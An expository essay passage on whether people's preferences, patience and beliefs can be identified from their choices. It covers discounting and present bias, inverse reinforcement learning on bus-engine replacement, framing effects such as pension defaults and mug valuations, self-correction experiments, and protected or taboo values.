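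Two of Savage's conditions restrict Nadia's preferences, but they don't rule this out. His third postulate requires her to rank prizes in the same order in every state, so she must prefer $100 to $50 whether she is healthy or ill. His fourth requires that her choice of which event to bet on not depend on the prize. Both conditions hold in both accounts of her. They exclude someone who wants an umbrella only when it rains, but they allow all of Nadia's prizes to matter four times as much in one state as in another. Savage's formula excludes that possibility by using the same utility numbers in every state, and no choice between bets can test whether he was right.

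Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind suggested in 1983 that we could also use choices under imagined beliefs. We could ask Nadia which ticket she would take if she knew her chance of falling ill was one half. If she already thinks the chances are even, she'll still be indifferent, but if money matters more to her when she is ill, she'll take the ticket that pays if she falls ill. Her answer would settle the question if we could trust it, but it is a stated preference, and she has to imagine believing something she may not believe.

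The bonus has the same complication. If Nadia expects to be richer next year, an extra $100 may be less useful to her then, so she could prefer to have it sooner without being impatient or doubting that it will come.

### A decision that comes up every month

Watching someone make the same kind of decision repeatedly gives an observer more evidence, but also more to work out. In the 1980s, John Rust studied how a manager decides each month whether to replace a bus engine. A new engine costs money now and makes breakdowns less likely later, so we might hope to learn from the manager's decisions how much he cares about later months.

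Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey what economists and computer scientists have found out about this kind of inference. If there are S situations and A options in each, they count

1 + S(A − 1) + S²A

unknowns. These are one discount factor, the rewards (taking one option in each situation as a zero point), and the person's beliefs about where each option leads. Behaviour supplies only S(A − 1) numbers, the probabilities of choosing each option. With ten mileage bands and two options, there are 211 unknowns and 10 known numbers. Some of the beliefs follow from others because probabilities add up to 1, but that only removes 20.

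A person's rewards remain uncertain even if we know their discount factor and beliefs. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone who moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. More generally, we can add a bonus for the situation a person is heading into and subtract the same bonus once they are there. With the right discounting, the two cancel and the person behaves exactly as before.

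In the extreme case, an explanation can leave out the future altogether. Suppose the manager replaces 30% of engines in the highest mileage band. In the standard model, the probability of an option is proportional to e raised to its value, which here includes later rewards. If we assume that he gets an immediate reward of log 0.3 for replacing such an engine and log 0.7 for keeping it, and that nothing later affects the choice, the model gives exactly 30%. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that an account of this kind fits any behaviour in which every option has some chance of being chosen. The expected future value is always zero in this account, so every discount factor fits equally well.

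The difference matters if his circumstances change. Suppose the company buys engines that never wear out. If he only wanted to avoid breakdowns, he'll stop replacing engines, but if he likes replacing engines with high mileage, he'll continue. But someone who only wants to compare maintenance schedules for the existing buses doesn't need to know which account is true. For a fixed discount factor, every reward function that fits his behaviour gives the same differences in value between schedules.

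Researchers can get a single answer in several ways, but each requires an assumption. They often fix the reward of one option in every situation. For example, a model of people reading a serial novel might give zero reward to quitting. Rawat and Rust warn that if the fixed reward is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly but still get the other rewards wrong. Researchers can also assume that the reward function depends on only a few features or, as in one of Shehab and colleagues' methods, that it changes as rarely as possible over time.

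A more promising approach is to find something that changes what people expect without changing their rewards. Suppose two managers pay the same for engines and repairs, but one runs hilly routes where engines wear out faster. If they treat engines of the same mileage differently, future wear must matter to them, and the size of the difference is evidence about how much. This inference works only if the managers have the same tastes and the observer knows what they believe about how hills affect wear.

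Economists usually fill in those beliefs by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's probabilities match the actual frequencies. That is a bad assumption for our question, because doubt is one of the two explanations we're trying to tell apart. Suppose employers like Nadia's pay 99% of the bonuses they promise, while Nadia is fully patient and thinks she has a 90% chance of getting hers. An economist who assumes she knows the true rate will calculate δ as 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91, and mistake her pessimism for impatience.

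### Does leaving it to the last day show impatience?

People who pay a parking fine on the last possible day look like procrastinators. The usual model of procrastination gives today's costs and benefits a weight of 1, tomorrow's a weight of βδ, the next day's βδ², and so on. If β is below 1, a person gives extra weight to the present, which economists call present bias. Suppose δ = 1 and β = 0.8, and a chore would take her 9 units of effort today or 10 tomorrow. Tomorrow's effort counts as only 8 today, so she puts the chore off. Asked a week in advance, she would choose the earlier day, because β would reduce the weight of both days equally.

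But a patient person may also wait, because tomorrow may be more convenient. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) examines whether an observer can tell present-biased people from patient ones by the day they finish a task. A small example shows the difficulty. Omar has two days to pay a fine, and if he misses both, he later pays a $10 penalty. The bother of paying varies, and he learns each morning how bad it is that day. In this example, δ is 1.

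| | No present bias (β = 1) | Present bias (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Bother, with probability ½ | $1 | $1 |
| Bother, with probability ¼ | $6 | $4 |
| Bother, with probability ¼ | $12 | $12 |
| How the penalty feels on day 2 | $10 | $5 |
| How waiting feels on day 1 | $4.50 | $2 |

Whichever column describes Omar, he pays on day 1 only if the bother is $1, so he has a 50% chance of paying that day. If he gets to day 2, he pays unless the bother is $12, so his chance is 75%. An observer who sees only when he pays can't tell whether he is present-biased.

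Heidhues and Strack prove that this happens with any number of days. If the costs and benefits of doing the task vary in the same way every day, the chance that someone who hasn't yet finished it will do so that day rises or stays level as the deadline approaches. A last-minute rush is therefore not evidence of present bias. With suitable daily costs, any β and any δ below 1 can also fit any pattern of this kind in which the chances are strictly between 0 and 1. This holds both for people who fully foresee their own present bias and for people who don't foresee it at all. In their example of a thirty-day parking fine, people with β = 1 and β = 0.8 never differ by more than half a percentage point in their chance of paying on a given day.

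Observers usually get an answer by assuming a shape for the distribution of daily payoffs. Heidhues and Strack test this on an imaginary person with no present bias, whose payoffs are spread evenly over a range. The observer knows δ, the average payoff, how much payoffs vary and the exact chance of finishing on each of five days. If she wrongly assumes a bell curve, her best estimate of β is about 0.82. If she assumes the extreme-value distribution, used in the standard model of the bus manager, it is about 0.57. The bell curve fits so well that she would have little reason to suspect a mistake. In a variant where the person is present-biased, longer records make her estimates worse.

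An observer could better explain the delay if she knew what people would pay each day to keep the option of finishing later. That option should lose value quickly as the days run out if people are waiting for a convenient day, and more slowly if impatience explains the delay. Even so, in this example she can learn almost nothing about β from five days of such answers. With twenty days, she can estimate it closely if she already knows δ.

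### Experiments with money and work

Many experiments on patience offer people a smaller payment soon or a larger one later. The results are hard to interpret because people don't have to spend money on the day they get it. Someone who can borrow at 5% should choose the later payment if waiting earns her more than 5%, however impatient she is, because she can borrow if she wants to spend now. Someone short of cash may take the early payment because her rent is due. People may also doubt that the experimenters will pay later.

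Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, avoided some of these problems by using unpleasant work, which people can't save or borrow so easily. Their participants at Berkeley transcribed blurry Greek letters and completed partly finished games of Tetris. They divided the tasks between two dates a week apart, at different exchange rates, so putting off one task might mean doing half a task or one and a half tasks later. They made these decisions a week before the first date and again when it arrived. The experimenters then picked one decision at random and held the participant to it. Everyone had to do some work on both dates, so nobody could skip logging in on one date by moving all the tasks to the other.

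When the first date came, people assigned it about 9% fewer tasks than they had planned. The researchers estimated β at about 0.89 for work and 0.97 for money in a companion experiment. This is better evidence than the timing of parking fines because the experimenters set the exchange rates and saw the same person decide about the same work twice. A constant risk that the study would be cancelled couldn't explain the change, since it would affect both decisions in the same way.

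Unexpected events could explain some of it. If people were sometimes busier than they expected and sometimes less busy, the differences should roughly cancel out across participants, unless most people were too optimistic about how much free time they would have. The researchers also offered participants a way to make their earlier plan more likely to count. A majority wanted it when it was free, and people whose decisions showed more present bias were more likely to want it. That fits present bias better than unexpected events, since someone who is only worried about being busy should want to keep her options open. But the wish to be bound was weak, since few would pay even 25 cents for it.

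A simpler explanation for the small effect for money may be that experimenters often delay even the earliest payment a little, so that all payments are equally inconvenient to collect. In *How Soon Is Now?*, Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020) compared payment right after a session with payment at the end of the day, in a laboratory in Kenya. They estimated β between 0.902 and 0.924, but only for payments made on the spot. They acknowledge a debate about whether such choices reflect impatience or a shortage of cash. People may also prefer immediate money because it is the only money they can be certain of.

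These experiments support the claim that people give extra weight to the present, at least when the work is tedious. They don't show that people care less about each later year than about the one before. Someone who discounts the future at a constant rate makes the same decision in advance and on the day, and so does a patient person who sees a constant risk that the future benefit won't come.

### Measuring beliefs separately

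The obvious next step is to find out how likely Nadia thinks she is to collect the bonus. If she puts the chance at 90%, her choice implies that δ is 1, and if she is certain of the money, it implies that δ is 0.9.

People's answers to such questions can be informative. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey, asks people how likely they are to live to a given age. Hurd and McGarry (2002), in *The Predictive Validity of Subjective Probabilities of Survival*, found that people who survived to the next round of interviews had rated their chances of reaching that age about 50% higher than those who died had. Economists who study saving can use these answers instead of assuming that everyone knows the official life tables.

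Economists sometimes prefer to infer beliefs from bets, because bets give people a reason to be accurate. Suppose Nadia has a ticket that pays $100 if she is healthy, and an experimenter looks for a lottery she finds equally good. She thinks she has an 80% chance of being healthy, but $100 would give her 25 units of utility if she were ill and only 6.25 if she were healthy. The ticket is therefore worth 0.8 × 6.25 = 5 to her. A lottery that pays $100 with probability p, whatever her health, is worth p × (0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 25) = 10p. She is indifferent when p is 50%, so the experimenter records a belief of 50% when her actual belief is 80%, and could get a more accurate answer by asking her.

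Bets work better when we have good reason to think we know what someone wants. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players that assumes a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some further restrictions, the researchers could work out how servers believed serve direction affects their chances of winning. Such a simple reward would be much harder to justify for someone deciding how much to save for old age.

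People's beliefs about their own future behaviour also matter. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) asked participants to predict how much tedious work they would choose to do on a later date. Participants chose less work when they had to do it immediately, but their predictions showed little sign that they expected this. The predictions help separate present bias from awareness of it, which the timing of a parking fine can't do.

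To use any of these answers, we have to assume that a person acts on the probability she reports. If Nadia says 90% but could be off by five points either way, δ could be anywhere from about 0.95 to 1, still assuming that it is no higher than 1. We also need to know how useful the money will be to her. Suppose she reports a 95% chance of collecting the bonus, which puts δ at about 0.95. If she also expects a pay rise that will make an extra dollar 5% less useful to her next year, then δ is almost exactly 1, and she cares about next year almost as much as today.

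## Is there a stable preference behind choices that change with presentation?

Every estimate of Nadia's patience in the last section depended on one offer, worded one way. Her employer could also have described it as a $100 bonus, due in a year, that she could collect today for a $10 fee. If she took the $90 under the first wording but waited under the second, we would have to decide which choice showed what she wanted before we could use it to estimate her patience.

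A frame is a feature of how someone presents a choice that should not matter to what the person choosing wants, such as the wording, the order of the options, or which option people get if they do nothing. When a frame changes what people choose, economists often say that it has distorted an existing preference. The alternative is that people form a preference when asked to choose, and that the frame helps shape it.

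### Bets, anchors, mugs and pensions

In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments on pairs of bets. One bet in each pair was fairly safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In their first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in six pairs and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

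Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. If the prices are right, the safe bet is as good to her as $4 and the long shot is as good as $6. Her choice would then mean that she prefers $4 to $6, so no single ranking fits both her choice and her prices.

People's social security numbers can affect the prices they offer. In a study published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines,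 so the order of their valuations looked sensible even though the amounts did not. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found much weaker effects on prices in 2012, so it is unclear how large the effect usually is.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a similar experiment with coffee mugs. The experimenters gave some students a mug and asked at which prices they would sell it back. They asked other students to choose between a mug and the same amounts of money. Everyone could leave with either a mug or some cash, but the median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. In another study, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. Even for the same delivery time, they picked unhealthy snacks more often when deciding in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier,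 than after lunch.

Defaults can matter for much larger decisions. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American health care and insurance firm that, in April 1998, began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they declined. Previously, new employees had to sign up. Using the firm's data, Goldin and Reck (2018) found in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* that 49.1% of the employees in their sample joined under the old rule and 85.9% under the new one. The firm added 50 cents to each dollar employees saved, up to 6% of salary, so the choice involved real money.

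### A hidden value or a new one

Suppose Lena would want at least $7 to sell a mug she had been given, but would take any amount above $3 if she were offered either the mug or cash. Perhaps the mug is worth $5 to her, and owning it adds $2 to that value while being offered cash as an alternative subtracts $2. Or perhaps she had no value for it until somebody asked, and she arrives at $7 when she owns the mug and thinks about losing it, but at $3 when she doesn't own it and thinks about gaining it.

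Both accounts predict both of Lena's answers. Even if the first is correct and she has a stable value for the mug, an observer can't tell from her answers what it is. She might value the mug at $3 and overprice it when she owns it, or value it at $7 and underprice it when she doesn't.

Her preference may also be only partly settled. She could be sure that she prefers the mug to $1 and $20 to the mug, but have no view about $5 until she has to choose. This would explain why the students in the anchoring study agreed about which wine was worth more but offered such different amounts. The original claim could then be partly true, since some of a person's rankings could exist beforehand while she forms others on the spot.

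### The inner rational agent

Many economists who study how to help people choose rely on the hidden-value account. They try to infer what a person would choose with full attention, full information and complete self-control, and they call the result her true or purified preference. Infante and colleagues object that this treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell, though they don't claim that anyone believes this literally. They object that economists assume the inner agent's preferences are consistent without explaining what reasoning would produce such preferences.

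The main example in *'On the Econ within'* (Infante and colleagues, 2016) is a man called Joe, who takes cake when a cafeteria displays it prominently but would take fruit if the fruit were in front. Hausman had argued that Joe really prefers fruit, because he cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges. Infante and colleagues reply that Joe may also care about small pleasures and spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he stands in front of the mirror, but if he had arrived without enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to take fruit. Asking Joe which of these moods represents his true self won't help if his answer also depends on where he is when we ask. Asking how happy each choice makes him won't help either, since his judgments of happiness also depend on what he is attending to.

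They add that psychologists can explain Joe's choice without mentioning errors. The display affects what he notices, and he gives more weight to what he notices. This part of the argument is weaker, because a psychologist could also explain why someone thinks that 7 × 8 is 54 without mentioning 56, and 56 would still be the right answer. But a sum has a right answer that doesn't depend on the person's state of mind. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices do too. If two suppliers sell identical electricity, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has probably made a mistake, but there is no such outside standard for the choices involving the mug and the cake.

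Hausman replied that economists can attribute a preference for fruit to Joe without imagining an inner agent who weighs everything. He also suggested experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues answered with preference reversals. Asking people to choose between two bets looks unbiased, and so does asking them to price each one, but the two methods give different rankings.

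*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purified preferences by distinguishing, roughly, between how a person reasons (procedural rationality) and whether her attitudes fit together (structural rationality). If purifying Lena's preferences only means making them fit together, we don't have to assume that a perfect reasoner inside her already has the answer.

This avoids the inner agent, but there is usually more than one way to make preferences fit together. Infante and colleagues describe a puzzle by Maurice Allais that shows this well:

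| | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Situation 2 | 11% chance of $500,000 | 10% chance of $2,500,000 |

Many people choose the safer gamble in situation 1 and the riskier one in situation 2. Expected utility theory rules out this combination, but it allows choosing the safer gamble both times or the riskier one both times. To satisfy the theory, these people would have to change one of their choices, but it could be either one. Similarly, Lena could become consistent by pricing the mug at $3 or at $7.

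Thoma (2020) calls the critique powerful in discussing a later book by Sugden that builds on this work. The critique is strongest against economists who treat inconsistent choices as proof of an underlying consistent preference. It doesn't show that people lack stable preferences, since most people who take the cake would presumably refuse something inedible wherever the cafeteria put it.

### Rankings that hold in every frame

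In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a criterion that doesn't depend on which account of Lena is true. One option ranks above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, however the choice is presented. In both frames, Lena keeps the mug rather than take $2 but gives it up for $8, so the mug ranks above $2 and below $8. Her answers about $5 conflict, so the criterion doesn't rank $5 against the mug. If the mug has a value to her, the criterion places it only somewhere between $3 and $7.

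An observer could narrow the bounds by ignoring frames she thinks mislead people. If she decides that owning a mug makes Lena overvalue it, only the $3 valuation remains. But then the observer has to know which frame reveals what Lena wants, which is what she was trying to avoid.

Goldin and Reck raise two practical problems. Observers usually see each person under only one frame, as when a new employee starts a job under one default, so they can't tell whose choices would stay the same under another. The criterion also doesn't cover people whose choices do change, and they are the ones a firm affects when it picks a default.

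### People whom the default does not move

Goldin and Reck's own method works even if each person chooses only once. Suppose 50% of a firm's new employees enrol in a pension when they must opt in. The firm then enrols the next group automatically, and 86% stay enrolled while 14% opt out.

Suppose also that the two groups are alike and that a default only ever pulls people towards itself. Then anyone who enrols when the default is to stay out would also be enrolled if enrolment were the default, so 50% would be in the plan under either rule. By the same reasoning, the 14% who opt out would be out under either rule. So 64% choose consistently, and 78% of them (50/64) choose to be in the plan. The other 36% go along with whatever the default is.

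Each conclusion about what people want needs further assumptions:

| Conclusion | Calculation | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 64% choose consistently | 50 + 14 | The two groups are alike, and defaults only pull people towards themselves |
| 78% of the consistent people prefer to enrol | 50/64 | The same, and the default doesn't change what people want, and anyone who chooses the same way under both rules chooses what she prefers |
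| Between 50% and 86% of everyone prefers to enrol | 50 + 0 to 50 + 36 | The same as for the 78% |
| 78% of everyone prefers to enrol | 50/64, applied to all | The same, and people who follow the default want to enrol as often as the others do |

The bounds in the third row are wide because we know nothing about what the 36% want. If none of them want a pension, the answer is 50%, and if all of them do, it is 86%.

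Some people might dislike being told what to do and enrol only when the firm hasn't already enrolled them. They would all opt out under the new rule, so they could make up at most 14% of the workforce. If they made up the full 14%, only 36% would always enrol, nobody would always refuse, and 50% would follow the default. The lower bound on the share of the whole workforce who prefer to enrol then falls from 50% to 36%, and the upper bound rises to 100%. So a majority could prefer to stay out of the plan even though at least half enrol under both rules. Among the consistent people, the share who prefer to enrol could be anywhere from 78% to 100%.

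Goldin and Reck can check this assumption only indirectly. If many people in a group resisted the default, enrolment in that group might fall after the change. It rose in every pay, age, sex and race group they could observe. This makes widespread resistance less likely, but a group could still include resisters if they were outnumbered by people who followed the default.

The default might also affect what employees want if they take it as advice. Under the new rule, the firm put 3% of an employee's salary into the plan unless she chose another rate. If employees thought the firm was recommending 3%, those it hadn't enrolled automatically might have moved their own contributions towards that rate, but they didn't.

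The method faces a harder problem when people make the same mistake under both rules. Someone who gives too much weight to this month's pay might refuse the pension whether she has to opt in or opt out. The method would count her as preferring to stay out, because it can correct for the default but not for a bias that both groups share.

For the actual firm, the method gives an estimate that 63.2% of employees choose consistently and that 77.7% of those employees prefer to enrol. The share of all employees who prefer to enrol is then between 49.1% and 85.9%. Goldin and Reck also found that in groups where a larger share of employees chose consistently, a larger share of the consistent employees preferred to enrol. If the same is true across individuals, people who follow the default want the pension less often than consistent employees do, and the upper bound falls to 77.7%.

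Estimating the share of all employees who prefer to enrol requires a theory of why people follow defaults. If employees whose choice depends on the default want the pension as often as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race, the share is about 75%. Another theory is that people act against a default when they have enough at stake to justify the effort. Under one version of that theory, the share is about 69%. Both figures are majorities, so a firm that only wanted to know what most employees prefer wouldn't need to choose between the theories.

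Researchers could learn more by changing how easily the default sways people without changing what they want. In the invented firm, suppose a shorter form raises enrolment under the opt-in rule from 50% to 56% and lowers it under the opt-out rule from 86% to 76%. Now 80% choose consistently, 16 points more than before. Of those 16 points, 6 are people who want to enrol and 10 are people who don't. So 6/16, or about 38%, of the people who became consistent wanted a pension, and the bounds on the share of all employees who want one narrow to between 56% and 76%.

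These calculations assume that all employees have a preference about pensions. If the people who follow the default have none, then the 78% describes everyone who has a preference, and there is nothing to estimate for the rest. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that someone who holds this view would measure preferences only for people whose choices don't change with the default. The enrolment figures are consistent with both this view and the assumption that everyone has a preference.

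### Letting people correct themselves

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people to judge their own inconsistencies. They showed 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, six rules of consistent choice. One was transitivity, which requires that if you choose A over B and B over C, you also choose A over C. Another was about irrelevant alternatives. If you choose A from A, B and C, you should also choose A when only A and B are available. For each rule, participants decided whether to have the experimenters apply it for them or to choose for themselves.

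Participants then chose between lotteries that had led people to break these rules in earlier studies. If a participant had asked for a rule and then broken it, the experimenters showed her the rule next to her choices. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. Any of these decisions could determine what she earned.

Participants asked for the rules about 85% of the time. To see whether they would ask for any rule they were offered, the experimenters also offered the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A in the transitivity example. Participants asked for these only about 10% of the time. But those who asked for a rule were no more likely to follow it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

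Participants' choices conflicted with a rule in 468 cases. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of these cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck count the original choices in that 47% as mistakes. The share of conflicts in which participants changed their choices ranged from 79% and 78% for two of the simpler rules to 29% for dominance, the rule that you should take a lottery if it gives you a better chance of winning any given amount or more.

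Some people may change their choices to please the experimenters or to follow whatever rule is on the screen. If so, they should also change them to fit the opposite of a sensible rule. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and found that people moved towards the sensible rule more often than towards its opposite for only two of the six rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. The evidence is weak for some of the other four because few people had asked for the opposite rule, leaving only seven conflicts to compare in one case. It is better for independence, the rule that people break in Allais's puzzle. In an online experiment that Nielsen and Rehbeck ran with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts and to fit its opposite in 31%.

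Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 people on irrelevant alternatives. Participants corrected 21% of their violations of the sensible rule, compared with 7% of their violations of the opposite rule. This supports the original finding for the sensible rule, although the effect is much smaller. About half of the participants had also asked for the opposite rule, which suggests that many of them didn't understand what they were agreeing to.

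Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the presentation and got a very different answer. They left out the silly rules, which might have made the sensible ones look better than they were. They called the rules "choice assistants", and they let all 237 participants in their main sample review every choice, including people who had never asked for a rule. They also showed what both lotteries would pay for the same random number, as in this example:

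| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but lottery 1 gives a 42% chance of €9 and lottery 2 only 38%. Lottery 1 therefore dominates lottery 2. But someone who takes lottery 1 has a 20% chance of winning nothing and seeing that she could have had €30 from lottery 2. If she would hate that, she has a reason to take lottery 2.

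Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the participant ended up endorsing the rule and following it, and intentional if the participant rejected the rule and kept breaking it. Only a quarter of the patterns they recorded fitted either description, since in most of the others nobody broke the rule. Of those that did fit, about 70% were intentional and 30% mistakes, though for dominance the two were about equally common.

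The two studies used different lotteries and counted mistakes differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. But their disagreement is a problem for anyone who hopes that revision will reveal a true preference, because the revision screen is another frame. Participants may side with the rule when it looks like the correct answer, and with their original choice when the screen gives them a reason for it.

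Some people seem to use a rule to make up their minds. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants wrote that the choices that broke the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and that they had changed them all to follow it. That sounds more like settling a close call than discovering a preference. In the online experiment, people with below-average scores on a set of trick puzzles changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped the rule (36% against 17%). People with above-average scores did each about equally often. If revision mainly uncovered what people wanted, it would be odd that the less reflective participants were the ones who moved towards the rule.

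Other revisions look more like corrections. Someone who changes her answer after noticing that she misread a probability can plausibly call her first answer a mistake. Herweg and colleagues also report that people who reconsider earlier choices, without hearing about any rule, tend to become more consistent with expected utility theory. These people can't be deferring to a rule they were shown. But they may have formed a preference while reconsidering, since someone who has just made up her mind can also choose consistently.

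Experimenters could test more directly whether people who start in different frames arrive at the same valuation. They could give half of a group a mug they could sell, offer the other half a choice between a mug and cash, and then show everyone both questions and let them revise their answers. If sellers and choosers both moved to $5, that would support the hidden-value account, though they might just be splitting the difference. If the sellers stayed near $7 and the choosers near $3 after thinking about both questions, it would be hard to say what the frame had distorted. The experimenters would also need to vary which question people saw first because, as Goldin and Reck point out, the order of the frames can change what people choose.

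## Are some values beyond any trade-off?

Lena would give up her mug for $8 in either frame. People often claim that other things have no such price, and that no amount of money would make up for losing a friend or cutting down an ancient forest. A claim like this can mean three things:

- A person gives one good absolute priority over another if she ranks any gain in the first, however small, above any amount of the second. This is also called lexical priority, because a dictionary works the same way: the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters match.
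- Two options are incomparable for her if she ranks neither above the other and doesn't rank them as equal either.
- She refuses a trade-off if she won't name a price or consider an offer. This describes what she does, and leaves open why she does it.

Philosophers have used "incommensurable" for the first two and for many other things. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls the result "a jumble of loosely related ideas".

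Someone who is indifferent between two flats ranks them equally, so she'll take whichever gets $10 cheaper. Someone who is undecided may rank one flat higher but need another visit to work out which. If the flats are incomparable for her, she has no ranking for a visit to uncover, though she might form one later.

James Griffin also described a weaker kind of priority, which he called discontinuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that enough of one good then outranks any amount of the other. For example, someone might skip an evening with friends to earn overtime pay but refuse to give up her last friend for any amount of money.

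### A very high price looks like no price

Mina says that her brother's life has absolute priority over money. Her friend Tom thinks she has a price for risks to her brother's life, but a very high one. Suppose an experimenter could offer her up to $1 million to accept such a risk, and the smallest risk he offers is 1 in 10,000.

If Tom is right, Mina has an exchange rate of K dollars for her brother's life, and a risk of probability p is as bad for her as losing p × K dollars. If K is $20 billion, even the smallest risk is as bad as losing $2 million, so she refuses every offer, just as she would if his life had absolute priority. When two options carry the same risk, both accounts predict that she'll take the one with more money.

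Suppose the lesser good never exceeds Y units, and p is the smallest probability anyone has tested of getting one unit of the greater good. Then any exchange rate above Y/p produces the same choices as absolute priority.

| Largest payment (Y) | Smallest risk (p) | Exchange rates that look like absolute priority |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 100 | Above $100 million |
| $1 million | 1 in 10,000 | Above $10 billion |
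| $1 million | 1 in 10 million | Above $10 trillion |
| $1 billion | 1 in 10 million | Above $10 quadrillion |

A bolder experimenter can move down the table, but the last column will always contain some finite rates. Mina's refusal of $1 million for a 1 in 10,000 risk does rule out every rate below $10 billion. But as with the music listener's log, more evidence of the same kind won't help us choose between the remaining accounts.

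One acceptance would be more decisive. If Mina understands the risk and deliberately takes that offer, her rate is at most $10 billion and the claim of absolute priority is false.

The sentence "no sum of money would make up for his death" could be true even then. Suppose the value of money levels off for Mina, so that no fortune is worth more than 100 units to her, while her brother's life is worth a million. No payment could compensate her for his certain death. But a 1 in 100,000 risk of his death is an expected loss of only 10 units, which a large enough payment would outweigh. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, identify such a ceiling as the exception to the rule that if you'd accept a small chance of a loss for some benefit, you should accept a large chance of it for a large enough benefit.

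### Risks that people and governments accept

People accept small risks of death in everyday life. Baron and Leshner mention the usual reply to someone who says she would never trade life for money, which is to ask if she would cross the street to collect $1,000. If she would, knowing that crossing adds a 1 in 10 million chance of being killed, then she values her own life at no more than $10 billion. That limit is very high, but it is enough to show that she doesn't give her life absolute priority over money. Almost everything people do changes their risk of dying a little, so someone who did give her own life absolute priority would hardly ever base a decision on money.

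She could answer that she'll spend the $1,000 on new brakes, in which case she is trading one risk to her life for another. Or she could say that she treats a chance as small as 1 in 10 million as zero. The second answer is harder for a government to maintain. If ten million people each take such a risk, on average one of them will die, so a government that refused to trade any life for money could not ignore it.

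Governments do make such trades. Baron and Leshner's examples are health budgets too small to vaccinate every child or to screen everyone for colon cancer. Suppose a screening programme would prevent one death for every $20 million. If a government spends $20 million on a concert hall instead, it has valued the hall more than preventing a death. If it spends the money on ambulances that prevent two deaths, it has only traded lives for lives, which is compatible with giving life absolute priority. So only spending that saves no lives is evidence of such trades, and even that shows what a government decided, which may differ from what any particular voter wants.

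Baron and Leshner don't think such behaviour proves that people are insincere. Someone who learns that she has acted against a value may regret the action and keep the value. But she would then have to regret many everyday actions, including most shopping trips.

### Things people say they would never do

In the 1990s, Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca began to study what they called protected values, which people resist trading for anything else, especially money. *Protected Values* (1997) proposed that these values express absolute rules about actions rather than consequences. Following such a rule is different from giving an outcome absolute priority. Suppose that opening a dam would save twenty species of fish but wipe out two others downstream. Mina would open the dam if the survival of species had absolute priority for her, but she would leave it shut if she had an absolute rule against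 causing extinctions.

Baron and Leshner asked 63 people about the dam and seven similar cases. Those who held more protected values tended to accept less harm from their own action to prevent a greater harm, which fits the idea that protected values are rules about actions. But *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* reports the opposite pattern for environmental scenarios, where people with protected values tended to prefer acting, and those values more often expressed a duty to do something than a ban on doing it.

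Philip Tetlock's research suggests another reason for refusing. He calls an exchange of something sacred for something ordinary, such as a life for money, a taboo trade-off. In a 2000 study, he and his colleagues described a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a sick boy and spending the money on other hospital needs. Participants thought less of the administrator if he had deliberated for a long time, even if he then saved the boy. When he instead had to choose which of two boys to save, they thought better of him if he had deliberated for longer. If merely considering a price makes people look bad, they have a reason to refuse whether or not there is a price they would accept.

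Baron and Leshner also tested whether people still refuse trade-offs when the question changes. They read 13 situations to 50 students and asked whether each would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. The students answered "never" 57% of the time, ranging from 28% for eating tuna when the boats kill dolphins to 90% for a company dumping its trash in a river. The interviewer then asked them to try to think of benefits that would be great enough. They thought of some for about half of their refusals, but withdrew only about a tenth of them.

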